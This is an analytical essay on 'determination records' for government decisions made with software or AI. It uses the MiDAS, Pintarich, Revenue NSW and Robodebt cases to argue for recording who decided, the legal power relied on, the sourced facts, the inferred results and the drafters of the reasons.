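# Determination Records for Government Decisions Made with AI

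## What a determination record is and why one is needed

A determination is an agency's decision on one person's case that affects a right, a benefit, a duty or a penalty, such as refusing a visa or demanding repayment of a debt. A determination record is a structured account of one such decision in which software played a part. It names whoever made the decision, separates sourced facts from results that a rule or model inferred, and describes what the software did. It also states who can replace the decision on review and what the person consented to. Agencies have long kept case files, but software now performs steps between the evidence and the outcome that an ordinary file may not capture, as Michigan learned from a fraud-detection system that used hardly any AI.

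### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, built under a contract worth more than $47 million. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports, going back six years, and flagged mismatches as possible fraud.

Five claimants later sued the companies and officials behind MiDAS. In a 2020 ruling in that case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure. After raising a flag, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days (14 if she corresponded on paper), the system recorded by default that she had knowingly lied to get benefits. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not given false information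 on purpose. The program could not establish intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. It then sent notices and demands for payment and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency garnished wages.

Some of the flags came from bad arithmetic. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job that February. According to a lawsuit, the agency divided this sum by the quarter's 13 weeks and concluded that he had earned $723.62 a week, even in weeks when he had no work.

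Over two years the agency charged more than 40,000 people and billed them for their original benefits, a 400 percent fine, and interest, which together came to about five times the benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff in the federal case, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

The well-known 93% error rate comes from the agency's own partial re-check, although some later accounts credit the state auditor. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. The agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The final rates were lower. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer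 had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The same announcement says that in most of the reversals the person had received money they had no right to but had not meant to cheat, which later accounts tend to omit. The 93% is therefore the rate of false fraud findings, not the share of people who owed nothing.

The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The settlement required the state to suspend collection on the automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) put the number of cases under re-review at about 50,000. Refunds came to more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved $20 million in damages for about 3,000 people,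 according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

### What the file could not tell anyone

The agency gave the people it accused little information about the allegations. Its new questionnaire left out the facts behind the allegation, which its old form had included. The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither explained why it thought the claimant had lied. Brian Russell, an electrician who lost an $11,000 tax refund, told Undark that he called the agency "probably hundreds of times" to find out why. The state auditor found that about 90 percent of calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

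The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was later less critical of the notices. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the court observed that they did name the benefit period, the employer, the fraud finding and the statute. It held two agency supervisors immune because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. But that ruling was about liability, and a notice can meet that legal standard while leaving its reader unable to reconstruct the finding.

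Judges who heard appeals had trouble too. A Detroit Free Press investigation, carried in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, collected their decisions. One judge learned that a benefit determination from June 2013 could "not be located because it predates MiDAS". A supervisor sent another appeal back because the agency could not re-create its own decision for a hearing. In a fraud case, the claimant had faxed in his form, but the agency had scanned it into a document store that MiDAS could not read, and the decision took no account of his answer.

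It was hard even to tell who had made a decision. The MiDAS status screen showed either a staff member's name or the word "batch", which meant that the program had changed the status by itself. An agency witness reviewed the file of one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, and concluded that an examiner had made the fraud determinations. The district court pointed out that "batch" appeared beside each of the deciding steps, which had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A staff member's name would have done little to settle the question, because staff applied the same decision rules as the program.

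### The six questions

A determination record has to answer six questions, and to do so from the day of the decision.

1. **Who decided?** The record names the author, meaning the person or office that made the decision in law and must answer for it. "Batch" cannot be the author. Miller, in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*, writing from the office of the New South Wales Ombudsman, explains that legislatures give such powers to legal persons, and that nobody can delegate them to a tool.
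2. **On what facts?** A sourced fact is one that a reader can trace to an identified document, database entry or witness. Carmelita Colvin's fraud charge rested on her employer's report that she had quit. At a hearing in late 2019 the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. Had the file tied "quit" to its source, someone could have asked about that source years earlier.
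3. **With what inferences?** An inferred result is a statement that a rule, model or person derived from other data. Grifka's total earnings were a sourced fact and his weekly wage was an inferred result, but the agency used both as facts. (Australia's Robodebt scheme is the larger case of wrongly calculated debts.)
4. **What did the software do?** This covers the program and its version, the rules or model it applied, what it produced, and what a person then did with the output.
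5. **Who can replace the decision?** Some reviewers have substitution power, the legal power to put a different decision in place of the original. Others can only send the case back.
6. **What did the person consent to?** Hyon Pak agreed to receive the agency's letters electronically. In December 2014 the agency posted four fraud determinations to his online account, concerning benefits that had ended in 2012, and he said he learned of them when the government took his tax refund in 2016. His agreement made him responsible for checking the account. A consent record would hold the terms, the date, the purpose and any withdrawal, so that a reviewer could judge how far the agreement reached.

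### Four documents that people confuse with it

The notice is the letter in which the agency tells the person the outcome, its consequences, and how and by when to appeal. It is often the only document the person sees. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the notice include enough detail for people to understand how the agency reached its decision and what they must present to contest it. A good notice would draw on the determination record, but it can still leave things out or go to an old address.

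A statement of reasons is the author's explanation of why the facts and the law led to the outcome. It belongs in the record, but on its own it usually omits the software version, the evidence that never reached the decision-maker, and the powers of the next reviewer. Software can also shape the reasons. Disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must work through the screens of a program called eCAT, which generates the official explanation that judges later read. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* objects that if such a program blocks a line of analysis, the explanation does not show the omission and a court has no reason to ask about it.

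A decision log consists of the time-stamped events that a system stores automatically while it processes a case. MiDAS had one, and its "batch" entries cast doubt on the agency's witness. But the entries show a case moving from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" without giving the grounds for the decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly distinguishes compliance logging, which typically records that a decision occurred and which system made it, from a fuller trace that includes the available data, the model version and the thresholds.

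A public register lists the systems an agency uses and describes each in general terms. People can learn from it about tools they had never heard of, which matters because Miller found that Australian agencies had no general duty to report their use of such tools and did not appear to tell people routinely. But Russell could not have learned from even a thorough register entry why the agency wanted $22,000 from him, because the entry would describe the system, not his case.

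### Automated and AI-assisted decisions

An automated decision is a determination that software produces without a person deciding the individual case. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes using a score, summary, recommendation or draft from software. Much of the literature calls both "automated decision-making", which is convenient for surveys of government technology but unhelpful for establishing who decided a particular case.

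In a current example of the assisted kind, Michigan's health department uses an AI tool, running on Google's Vertex AI platform, to read food-assistance cases and flag discrepancies. A spokesperson quoted in Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* said that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions. That may well be true, but checking it in a given case would mean seeing what the tool flagged, what the worker looked at, and whether the worker ever went against the flag.

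The MiDAS figures give some reason to check human review. Cases handled by an investigator were reversed about half as often as computer-only cases, but their 44 percent reversal rate is still a terrible result. Investigators may also have received a different mix of cases, so the gap is a poor measure of what their judgment added. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* sets a more demanding test, under which review counts when a responsible individual confirms that the output is correct and is willing to stand behind it. The guidance asks agencies to document who gives final approval but lets them decide whether to log individual reviews.

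### Who reads the record

The person affected reads the determination record to find the statement worth disputing, which in Grifka's case would have been one number. The other readers' needs depend on their powers.

In merits review, the reviewer decides what the right decision is and can usually substitute it for the original, while in judicial review a court decides whether the original was lawful and usually sends the case back if it was not. Michigan's appeal route has both. A claimant could ask the agency for a redetermination, then go to an administrative law judge, then to an appellate commission, and only then seek judicial review in a state court.

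A merits reviewer needs the evidence itself and must be able to add to it. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency noted that hearings often brought out facts it had never received. A court relies more on the legal authority, procedure and reasons at the time of the decision. If the software has changed, the court also needs to be able to recover the old version. Landau and colleagues therefore ask for version control and thorough recordkeeping, so that the same inputs still produce the same output when someone challenges the decision.

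Auditors want the same fields across thousands of cases. Years after the first charges, and partway through its re-review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found that it had averaged quarterly wages in 72 percent of the decisions it was reversing (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). If every file had marked its averaged wages as inferred, an auditor could probably have found the pattern with a database search in 2014.

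### How established the idea is

No official standard or agency pilot appears to both use the name "determination record" and include all six answers. The record described here combines parts that were developed separately in laws, working tools and proposals.

Determination records build on administrative law, under which a decision has an author and reasons, and the agency has a duty to keep a file. Miller lists adequate documentation as one of administrative law's four basic requirements for good decision-making. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that the traditional file will be inadequate once advanced AI makes decisions, because any reasons the model has lie in internal activity that people cannot yet interpret.

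Logs and provenance (the record of where data came from and what steps changed it) come from computing. The most developed proposal of this type covered here is the Decision Event Schema, a data format that Solozobov (2026) designed for uses such as risk scoring and fraud detection in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*. Its six groups of fields cover a decision's context, logic, links to other systems, quality, timing and any human override. No group is devoted to a reviewer's legal powers or to consent, and the models for those come from appeal statutes and privacy practice, respectively. The proposal closest in name to the determination record dates from November 2026. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what a decision record must preserve when a still unsettled claim takes effect as an official status.

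## Naming the author of the decision and of its reasons

Identifying a determination's author starts with the statute, which gives each power to a particular minister, commissioner, or agency with its own legal personality. The power-holder rarely handles cases. Other officials do the work, either as delegates or in the power-holder's name.

A delegate receives the power, usually through a written instrument, and exercises it independently within the instrument's limits. An official who acts in a minister's name has no separate power, and courts treat the act as the minister's own. This is the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) bases the principle on necessity, since no parliament expects one person to carry out every step of every case. The Ombudsman, who oversees agencies in New South Wales, Australia, thought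 the same reasoning could cover some help from machines. But courts have so far applied the principle only to human helpers, efficiency alone does not justify using it, and the power-holder must keep control throughout.

### A letter that was not a decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had the power to do this and had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could act in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

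On 8 December, a few days after the two men had spoken, the tax office sent Pintarich a letter with the Deputy Commissioner's signature block. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a figure "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that the letter had been a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

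Celantano testified that he keyed some data into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of templates, and that the letter then went out from another location without his reading it. He could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He said he had made no decision on the interest because he believed he could not waive so much, but he had full legal authority to do so.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached that conclusion. They accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought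 the situation "unlikely to arise very often". The court also refused to let Pintarich argue on appeal that the letter was a binding contract or promise, which he had not raised at trial.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines do more of the deciding. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Celantano was doing his job and had authority to act on the request. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets back a wrong version and signs it unread. If agencies could disown such letters because an officer had privately intended something else, nobody could safely act on one. Pintarich's bank, for example, may have lent money that it would not have lent without the letter.

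Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare. He was probably right, since any agency that generates letters with templates or language models risks sending text that differs from what the official meant. But the majority's view stands, because the High Court declined to hear a further appeal. The tax office later adopted the two-part test, in a statement that Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* called "troubling".

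This letter named an office, but nothing linked its text to a question that somebody had answered. The best evidence of this was Celantano's own case note. He wrote that Pintarich would pay the tax "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. If the system had required him to enter an outcome for the interest request before it sent anything, he would have entered "not yet decided", and someone might have noticed the mismatch with the letter before the bank lent the money.

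### Garnishee orders that nobody made

The tax office at least had an officer to question, but Revenue NSW, the state's tax and debt agency, ran a system for three years without one.

A garnishee order requires a third party, typically a bank, to hand over a debtor's money, and the debtor gets no warning. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. From 2016 a database and a rule engine selected which people with unpaid fines to pursue and sent the major banks a file of orders every night. The engine's more than 130 rules required, among other things, that a person owe at least $20, be between 18 and 70, and not have contacted the agency in the past 14 days. Some of the people who complained to the Ombudsman, including people living on welfare payments, had been left with nothing in their accounts. At first neither the complainants nor the Ombudsman's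 staff knew that software was issuing the orders.

The NSW Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice, later found out that it had not, and hired counsel himself. His *Annexure A* (2021) reproduces the opinion by James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford. The Fines Act gives the power to make the order to the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who can delegate it to other public servants or authorise them to use it. Whoever uses it must first be "satisfied" that the Act permits enforcement against the person. They then "may" make the order, so they can choose between taking money from an account, seizing property and registering a charge on land.

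Under the original system, no authorised person had been satisfied of anything or made any choice. Counsel concluded that the process was unlawful, and that it did not appear possible "to identify any human decision-maker". In the meantime, Revenue NSW had told banks to leave a minimum balance in each account and had added a machine-learning model to screen out vulnerable people. Both changes made the system less harsh, but the orders were still made without a human decision-maker.

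In March 2019 the agency added a review by a staff member, who received a summary report with traffic lights for the criteria and approved the whole batch if all the lights were green. The report that counsel saw covered 7,386 people, and they understood that the reviewer would approve it without opening any individual file. An authorised person was now formally exercising the power, but counsel doubted that this person was really satisfied of anything or exercising any discretion. They thought one official might lawfully consider many debtors together, but not simply by relying on a green light.

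The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) found that the system was contrary to law until March 2019. It found the system "wrong" for the following three years because, even if officials were making lawful decisions, the system gave them no clear and complete basis for doing so and did not fully record what they decided. The state's Solicitor General advised that the version in use since May 2022 complies with the Fines Act, and the NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

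Requiring a human to look at every file would therefore go further than this law does. If one official approves 7,000 orders at once, each person's record should state that, identify the report the official saw, and set out what the official had to be satisfied of. The finding for 2019 to 2022 is a rare case of an oversight body faulting an agency partly because its records could not show who had decided what.

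### Legal answers to the missing author

Australia's federal parliament has often dealt with the problem through provisions known as deeming clauses. Under section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, for example, a decision by the computer program of the companies regulator, ASIC, "is taken to be a decision made by ASIC". The social security, child support and family assistance laws contain similar clauses.

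Such a clause ensures that someone is answerable for the output, but not that anyone has thought about it. ASIC's program allowed the name "Central Coast Surf Academy" although "Central Coast Surf School" was already on the register, because its coded rules did not treat the names as nearly identical. In law, ASIC was the author of this decision and of the similar ones the NSW Ombudsman lists. A tribunal upheld several of these, sometimes with obvious reluctance, but in three cases it refused to and applied the ordinary meaning of the words.

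The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, which the federal drafting office (OPC) last updated in March 2026, calls for express legislative authority before a system makes a decision under an Act. It also says the Act must nominate a natural person, "by position or title", who has ultimate responsibility, yet it lists the agency itself as a possible nominee, and an agency is not a natural person. In practice, the deemed author may be a department head who has never heard of the case. A record that gave only that person's title would be legally correct but quite misleading, so it should also state that the authorship is deemed.

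German law, by contrast, does not always require a name. Under section 37 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a written decision normally carries the signature or name of the head of the authority or of someone acting for the head. An authority that issues a decision with automatic equipment may omit both, but the decision must still identify the responsible authority. Section 35a permits fully automated decisions only where another law allows them and the authority has no discretion or room for assessment. The recipient therefore knows whom to sue but cannot tell from the document whether a person looked at the case.

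Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 allows automated decisions too, but it has a stronger documentation rule. For each written decision, the authority must keep a document that shows the date, the content, who decided, who presented the case and who else took part in the final handling. These entries work well for an AI-assisted decision, but a fully automated decision has nobody to list. Finland addressed that gap in 2023 by requiring an authority to adopt a formal deployment decision before it starts deciding cases automatically, so that there is an accountable approval of the system even when there is none for the individual case. A determination record could include Sweden's list of participants and a link to the deployment decision that Finland requires.

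In the United States, some federal benefit laws restrict who may decide. To certify households for food assistance, states must use staff hired under merit-system rules, which protect public employment from political patronage. Medicaid has comparable rules about eligibility. A contractor's software can therefore sort documents and flag discrepancies, as Michigan's food-assistance tool does, but a merit-hired worker has to make the determination. These hiring rules do not settle whether a worker who accepts every flag has made the determination, the same question that arose with Revenue NSW.

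### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, laws that authorise the practice and explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let an agency easily avoid this rule by putting a clerk at the end of the process and saying that the clerk decided.

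The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-information company, gave the lender a score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, but it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the person would get no explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the scorer would not have to.

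The case concerned private lending, but its reasoning extends to a caseworker who relies on a fraud score from a vendor or another agency. The caseworker remains the author of the decision under the benefit statute, while the supplier of the score may also be a decision-maker under data protection law. The record therefore has to identify the supplier and include some evidence of how heavily the caseworker relied on the score, such as how often staff in that office depart from the scores they receive.

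Ng (2025), in *Combatting the Code book forum*, reports no successful use of Article 22 in the United Kingdom but several in the EU, where courts have become more critical of token human involvement. One of the EU successes was an appeal by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, who had challenged opaque algorithms that managed, fined and fired workers.

### Control without authorship

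Legal tests like these concern whether a human was sufficiently involved. Walton (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Decision No One Authored* that a person can be fully in control of a decision and still not be its author. Walton uses "author" more strictly than administrative law does, to mean someone who has actually exercised judgment over the terms on which the decision is made.

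The main example is a recruiter whose firm buys a system that ranks applicants by how likely each is to be a "high performer". She can override any ranking, and the firm can say exactly who approved which applicant. But the vendor's settings and the firm's old hiring data determined what "high performer" meant. Nobody at the firm decided that this was what it wanted in an employee, although that is the central value judgment in the system.

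The usual remedy in AI ethics is "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define it by two conditions: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must trace back to a person who understands it. Walton replies that a system can meet both conditions while everyone involved takes the standard of merit as given. A defender could object that a system with a bad standard is not responding to the relevant reasons. Walton answers with a case in which the standard is correct but the operator still judges nothing. She accepts a ranking of support tickets, based on a definition that nobody disputes, without deciding how good a prediction must be before she acts on it.

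Walton identifies five points at which someone has to exercise judgment:

1. **Ends:** what the system is for.
2. **Standards:** what counts as a good output, by criteria from outside the model.
3. **Verification:** what someone must check, and against what.
4. **Acceptance:** the moment when a proposal becomes an act.
5. **Final form:** standing behind the result as it goes out.

People can settle the ends and standards once, apart from any individual case, but must exercise the other three kinds of judgment in each case. A doctor who uses AI to draft a clinical note exercises all five, even if she works fast. Her profession set the standards and she adopted them. She checks the draft against what happened during the visit, signs it and answers for it.

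This is a philosophical argument built on invented cases, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs, but it closely fits Revenue NSW. The staff member with the traffic lights may have contributed only acceptance, while the ends and standards were in rules that other people had written. A record with a single "decided by" field would have attributed all of it to that staff member. Walton wants people to be able to reconstruct who set the goal, chose the model, set the thresholds, verified the outputs and accepted the consequences. Walton concedes that no design can supply the judgment itself, because people can click past a forced check as easily as any other screen. A reviewer may therefore need more than a completed field, which is evidence only that someone had the opportunity to judge.

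### Who wrote the reasons

A decision and its written reasons can have different authors. Officials have long signed text that human assistants drafted, which raises the question of whether drafting by a language model is any different.

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, responds to Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings in unemployment appeals. He gives two replies to the idea that the model is just another clerk. He argues first that a clerk has some experience of the world and can grasp what a refusal will mean for the applicant, whereas a model only predicts words. He also argues that even a perfect clerk would not be enough where the law requires the decision-maker to think about the case personally.

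He takes the personal duty from *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that First Nations women held sacred. The minister was required to "consider" representations but relied on a summary of them. The judges held that staff could help him learn what was in the representations, but that he had to know their contents and weigh them himself. Justice Kiefel wrote that with only a summary, he would be considering "someone else's view of them".

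The duty is the better argument because it rests on the official however good the draft is, while the point about word prediction depends on what models can do, which keeps changing. But the duty has limits. The statute in *Tickner* expressly required the minister to consider particular material, and counsel in the Revenue NSW matter distinguished the Fines Act on that ground. Pasquale would not demand full reasons for a red-light ticket or a fishing licence, and doubts that a minister must read all 700 pages of submissions.

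Ng, a law professor at Monash University whose book prompted the exchange, agrees with him and describes the error as confusing producing a text with justifying a decision. In a system like Nevada's, the model makes the substantive determination and the human checks it for mistakes. Ng thinks these roles should be reversed. An official who always defers to the software may also have "fettered", or improperly restricted, their own discretion, which can make the decision unlawful in Australia and the UK. A formal right to override the software does not cure this if the official never uses it.

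It is hard to prove that an official considered a case, because a generated statement of reasons can read as though someone had weighed everything carefully even if the official spent ten seconds on it. Pasquale discusses "thoughtfulness audits", an idea from the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who had reservations about it because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify. Recording who or what drafted the reasons is a more modest step. It keeps readers from taking fluent prose as evidence that someone thought about the case, though it doesn't prove that anyone did. Keeping the draft as well as the final version would let a reviewer see what the official changed. Katie Miller, a former president of the Law Institute of Victoria whom the NSW Ombudsman quotes, put the burden on those who oppose disclosure, asking "why shouldn't a statement of reasons disclose technology assistance?"

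### Four fields

The cases point to four separate entries, which the table applies to Pintarich's interest request and to a garnishee order from after March 2019.

| Field | What it holds | Pintarich's interest request | Garnishee order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | The person or office; whether as power-holder, delegate, agent or deemed author; whether they considered the case alone or in a batch | Nobody yet; Celantano had the request | The authorised staff member, in a batch of thousands |
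| Legal power | The section used, the delegation or authorisation and its limits, and anything the decider had to be satisfied of | Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act; Celantano's authority, with no $75,000 cap in law | Section 73 of the Fines Act; satisfaction that the Act permits enforcement |
| Approver of the system | Who approved the rules, model, thresholds or templates, in which version and when | Whoever approved the letter template | Whoever approved the business rules and the traffic-light criteria |
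| Drafter of the reasons | The person, template or model that wrote the text, and who adopted it | A template, which nobody read before it went out | None, if the order carried no individual reasons |

For an automated decision, the agency should record in the decider field that no person considered the case, and then name the deemed author if the law provides one. If the law doesn't, the missing name is a sign that the decision may be invalid, and the agency should discover this before it sends the order.

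### Scapegoats and harassment

Walton's argument also gives a reason to hesitate before putting names on decisions. When no one has really judged the terms of a decision, blame still falls on someone, usually the front-line approver, who is the most junior and the easiest to replace. The agency dismisses that person, hires another to use the same system and appears to have dealt with the problem. A name field could make this easier. It could also expose staff to abuse from people who have just lost their benefits or had their accounts emptied.

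The approver field partly answers the first worry. If the record for a garnishee order also shows who adopted the rules, the staff member is no longer the only person to blame. The batch size also helps, because readers who see that one person approved 7,386 orders from a single report won't think that person is the whole explanation.

To reduce the risk of harassment, an agency can answer for a decision without publishing the clerk's name. Australian drafters name a position or title, and German authorities can lawfully send automated decisions without a personal name. The copy sent to the person affected could give the office, a contact point and a staff identifier. The agency would keep a list matching identifiers to names and would have to show it to a reviewer, court or auditor.

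An office title without the identifier would not be enough. Pintarich's letter bore a Deputy Commissioner's signature block, and the court could work out what had happened only because it could hear from Celantano. Procedural fairness also requires an unbiased decision-maker, and if the name is withheld, a person cannot object that the official is a former spouse or a business rival. Agencies would need a way to check a claim of bias against the identifier, or to release the name when the person gives a good reason for asking.

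## Separating sourced facts from inferred results

An agency can name the right official as the author of a decision and still base the decision on a number that appears in no document, as Michigan did with Kevin Grifka's weekly wage. To avoid this, the agency has to mark each statement the decision relied on as a sourced fact or an inferred result.

Inferred results can be wrong in different ways, so anyone checking one needs to know how it was produced. An average can be calculated correctly but rest on a false assumption, and a summary of a phone call may contain nothing false but leave out the caller's doubts. The working classification below therefore divides inferred results into five kinds.

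### Six kinds of statement

| Kind | Example | Source and date | Method and version | Uncertainty | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced fact | The employer reported paying her A$26,000 | The document, entry or witness; its date and the period it covers | How the agency obtained it | Known gaps or disputes | Whoever compared the entry with the original |
| Calculated value | She earned A$1,000 a fortnight | Every input, with its own date | The formula or rule and its version | Each assumption, and the evidence for it | Whoever confirmed that the assumptions fit this person |
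| Match between databases | The tax file and benefit file concern the same person but disagree | Both databases and the date of each extract | The fields compared and the matching rule | Possible mistaken identity; different definitions or periods | Whoever investigated the mismatch independently |
| Statistical prediction | High risk of fraud | The personal data used; the age of the training data | The model, its version and the threshold | Error rates, including for groups she belongs to | Whoever tested the model, and whoever looked for evidence in this case |
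| Generated summary | She left her job in December | The call, letter or interview, with a link | The model, its instructions and the unedited draft | Anything the original left open | Whoever compared it with the original, and what they changed |
| Human finding | She knowingly gave false information | The evidence the person saw; the date of the finding | The legal test and the reasons | Doubts and contrary evidence | The reviewer, if there was one |

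A statement's wording does not reliably show whether it is a human finding or a calculated value. In MiDAS, a rule produced the default finding that claimants who did not respond had knowingly lied, so that finding belongs with the calculated values even though it reads like a human one.

The OAIC, Australia's information and privacy regulator, made a similar proposal in a submission to the federal government. It suggested requiring agencies to record the inputs to automated systems, where those inputs came from, how accurate they are, and how the outputs affect decisions. The table requires more information than that, and staff would find it tedious to fill in by hand. But many entries are the same in every case that uses a given rule or model, so the system could copy them from a shared description and leave staff to add what is particular to the person.

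### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients had to report to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits. The tax office instead held the total that an employer had paid over a longer period, such as a year.

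The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the software spread the tax office's income total evenly over the fortnights and compared each result with what the person had reported. If this suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the software treated the averages as correct instead of their earlier reports and sent a debt notice. The government could then take tax refunds or money from bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors.

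A government that claims a debt should be able to show that the debt exists. Robodebt instead required people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, which were often hard to get. Centrelink already had people's own reports as evidence about the fortnights in question, though some of those reports may have been false.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By the end of May 2017, a merits review tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither followed nor appealed them. Few people reached the tribunal. Terry Carney, in a chapter of *Automated States*, edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), writes that it corrected 0.05 percent of robodebts. Centrelink's debt calculations were printouts full of acronyms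 that even tribunal members had to work to understand. In Sweden's student welfare programme, by contrast, case officers explained income discrepancies and let students correct wrong information immediately.

In November 2019, in the test case *Amato*, the government conceded that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that the debt was owed. The court's 2021 declarations extended this to everyone in the class action. A debt decision was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data to assume that someone earned more in a fortnight than they had reported, and had no evidence that the person's fortnightly income was likely to have been constant. Averaging can therefore be lawful, but only with supporting evidence such as a contract for regular hours.

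In 2020 the government began refunding what it had collected and reduced the unpaid averaged debts to zero. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle the class action. A royal commission later made thousands of documents public, which led to allegations that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. Justice Beach approved a second settlement in June 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. People who choose a fixed payment should have it by February 2027, and those who want an individual assessment by the end of July 2028. The new orders replaced the first settlement but left the declarations about averaging in place.

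Some people who got the letters did owe money. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action received nothing from the first settlement, because Centrelink had based their debts largely on payslips, bank statements and other information those people had supplied. So a mismatch with the tax data could be a useful reason to ask questions, but it couldn't prove a debt.

### How averaging creates a debt

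Take an invented claimant who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she draws benefit. She reports all of this correctly. Suppose that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200. The tax office has one figure for the year, A$26,000, and the calculation goes like this:

- Averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment in each benefit fortnight: 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$400
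- Supposed debt: 13 × A$400 = A$5,200

She owes nothing, because she had no income to deduct in any fortnight when she received benefit. The annual figure and the division are correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that she earned the money evenly over the year. Nobody had checked that assumption, and her own reports contradicted it.

The same A$26,000 also fits other histories. If she had secretly earned A$1,000 every fortnight, she really would owe A$5,200. If she had earned all of it while drawing benefit, she could owe as much as A$11,700. An annual total cannot show which of these happened, however carefully anyone processes it. The dates of the job would have settled the matter. Averaged over only the 13 fortnights she worked, her income is A$2,000 in each of them and zero in the rest, so she owes nothing.

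Uneven earnings are common among people who claim benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method is especially unsuited to students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who works full-time until the start of term and then claims a student payment is much like the invented claimant.

In her record, the A$26,000 would be a sourced fact, with the tax office as its source and a year as its period. Her fortnightly reports would also be sourced facts, with her as the source. The A$1,000 would be a calculated value that assumed constant earnings, and the space for evidence for that assumption would be empty. A system could block a debt notice until that space was filled.

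### Verifying a match before acting on it
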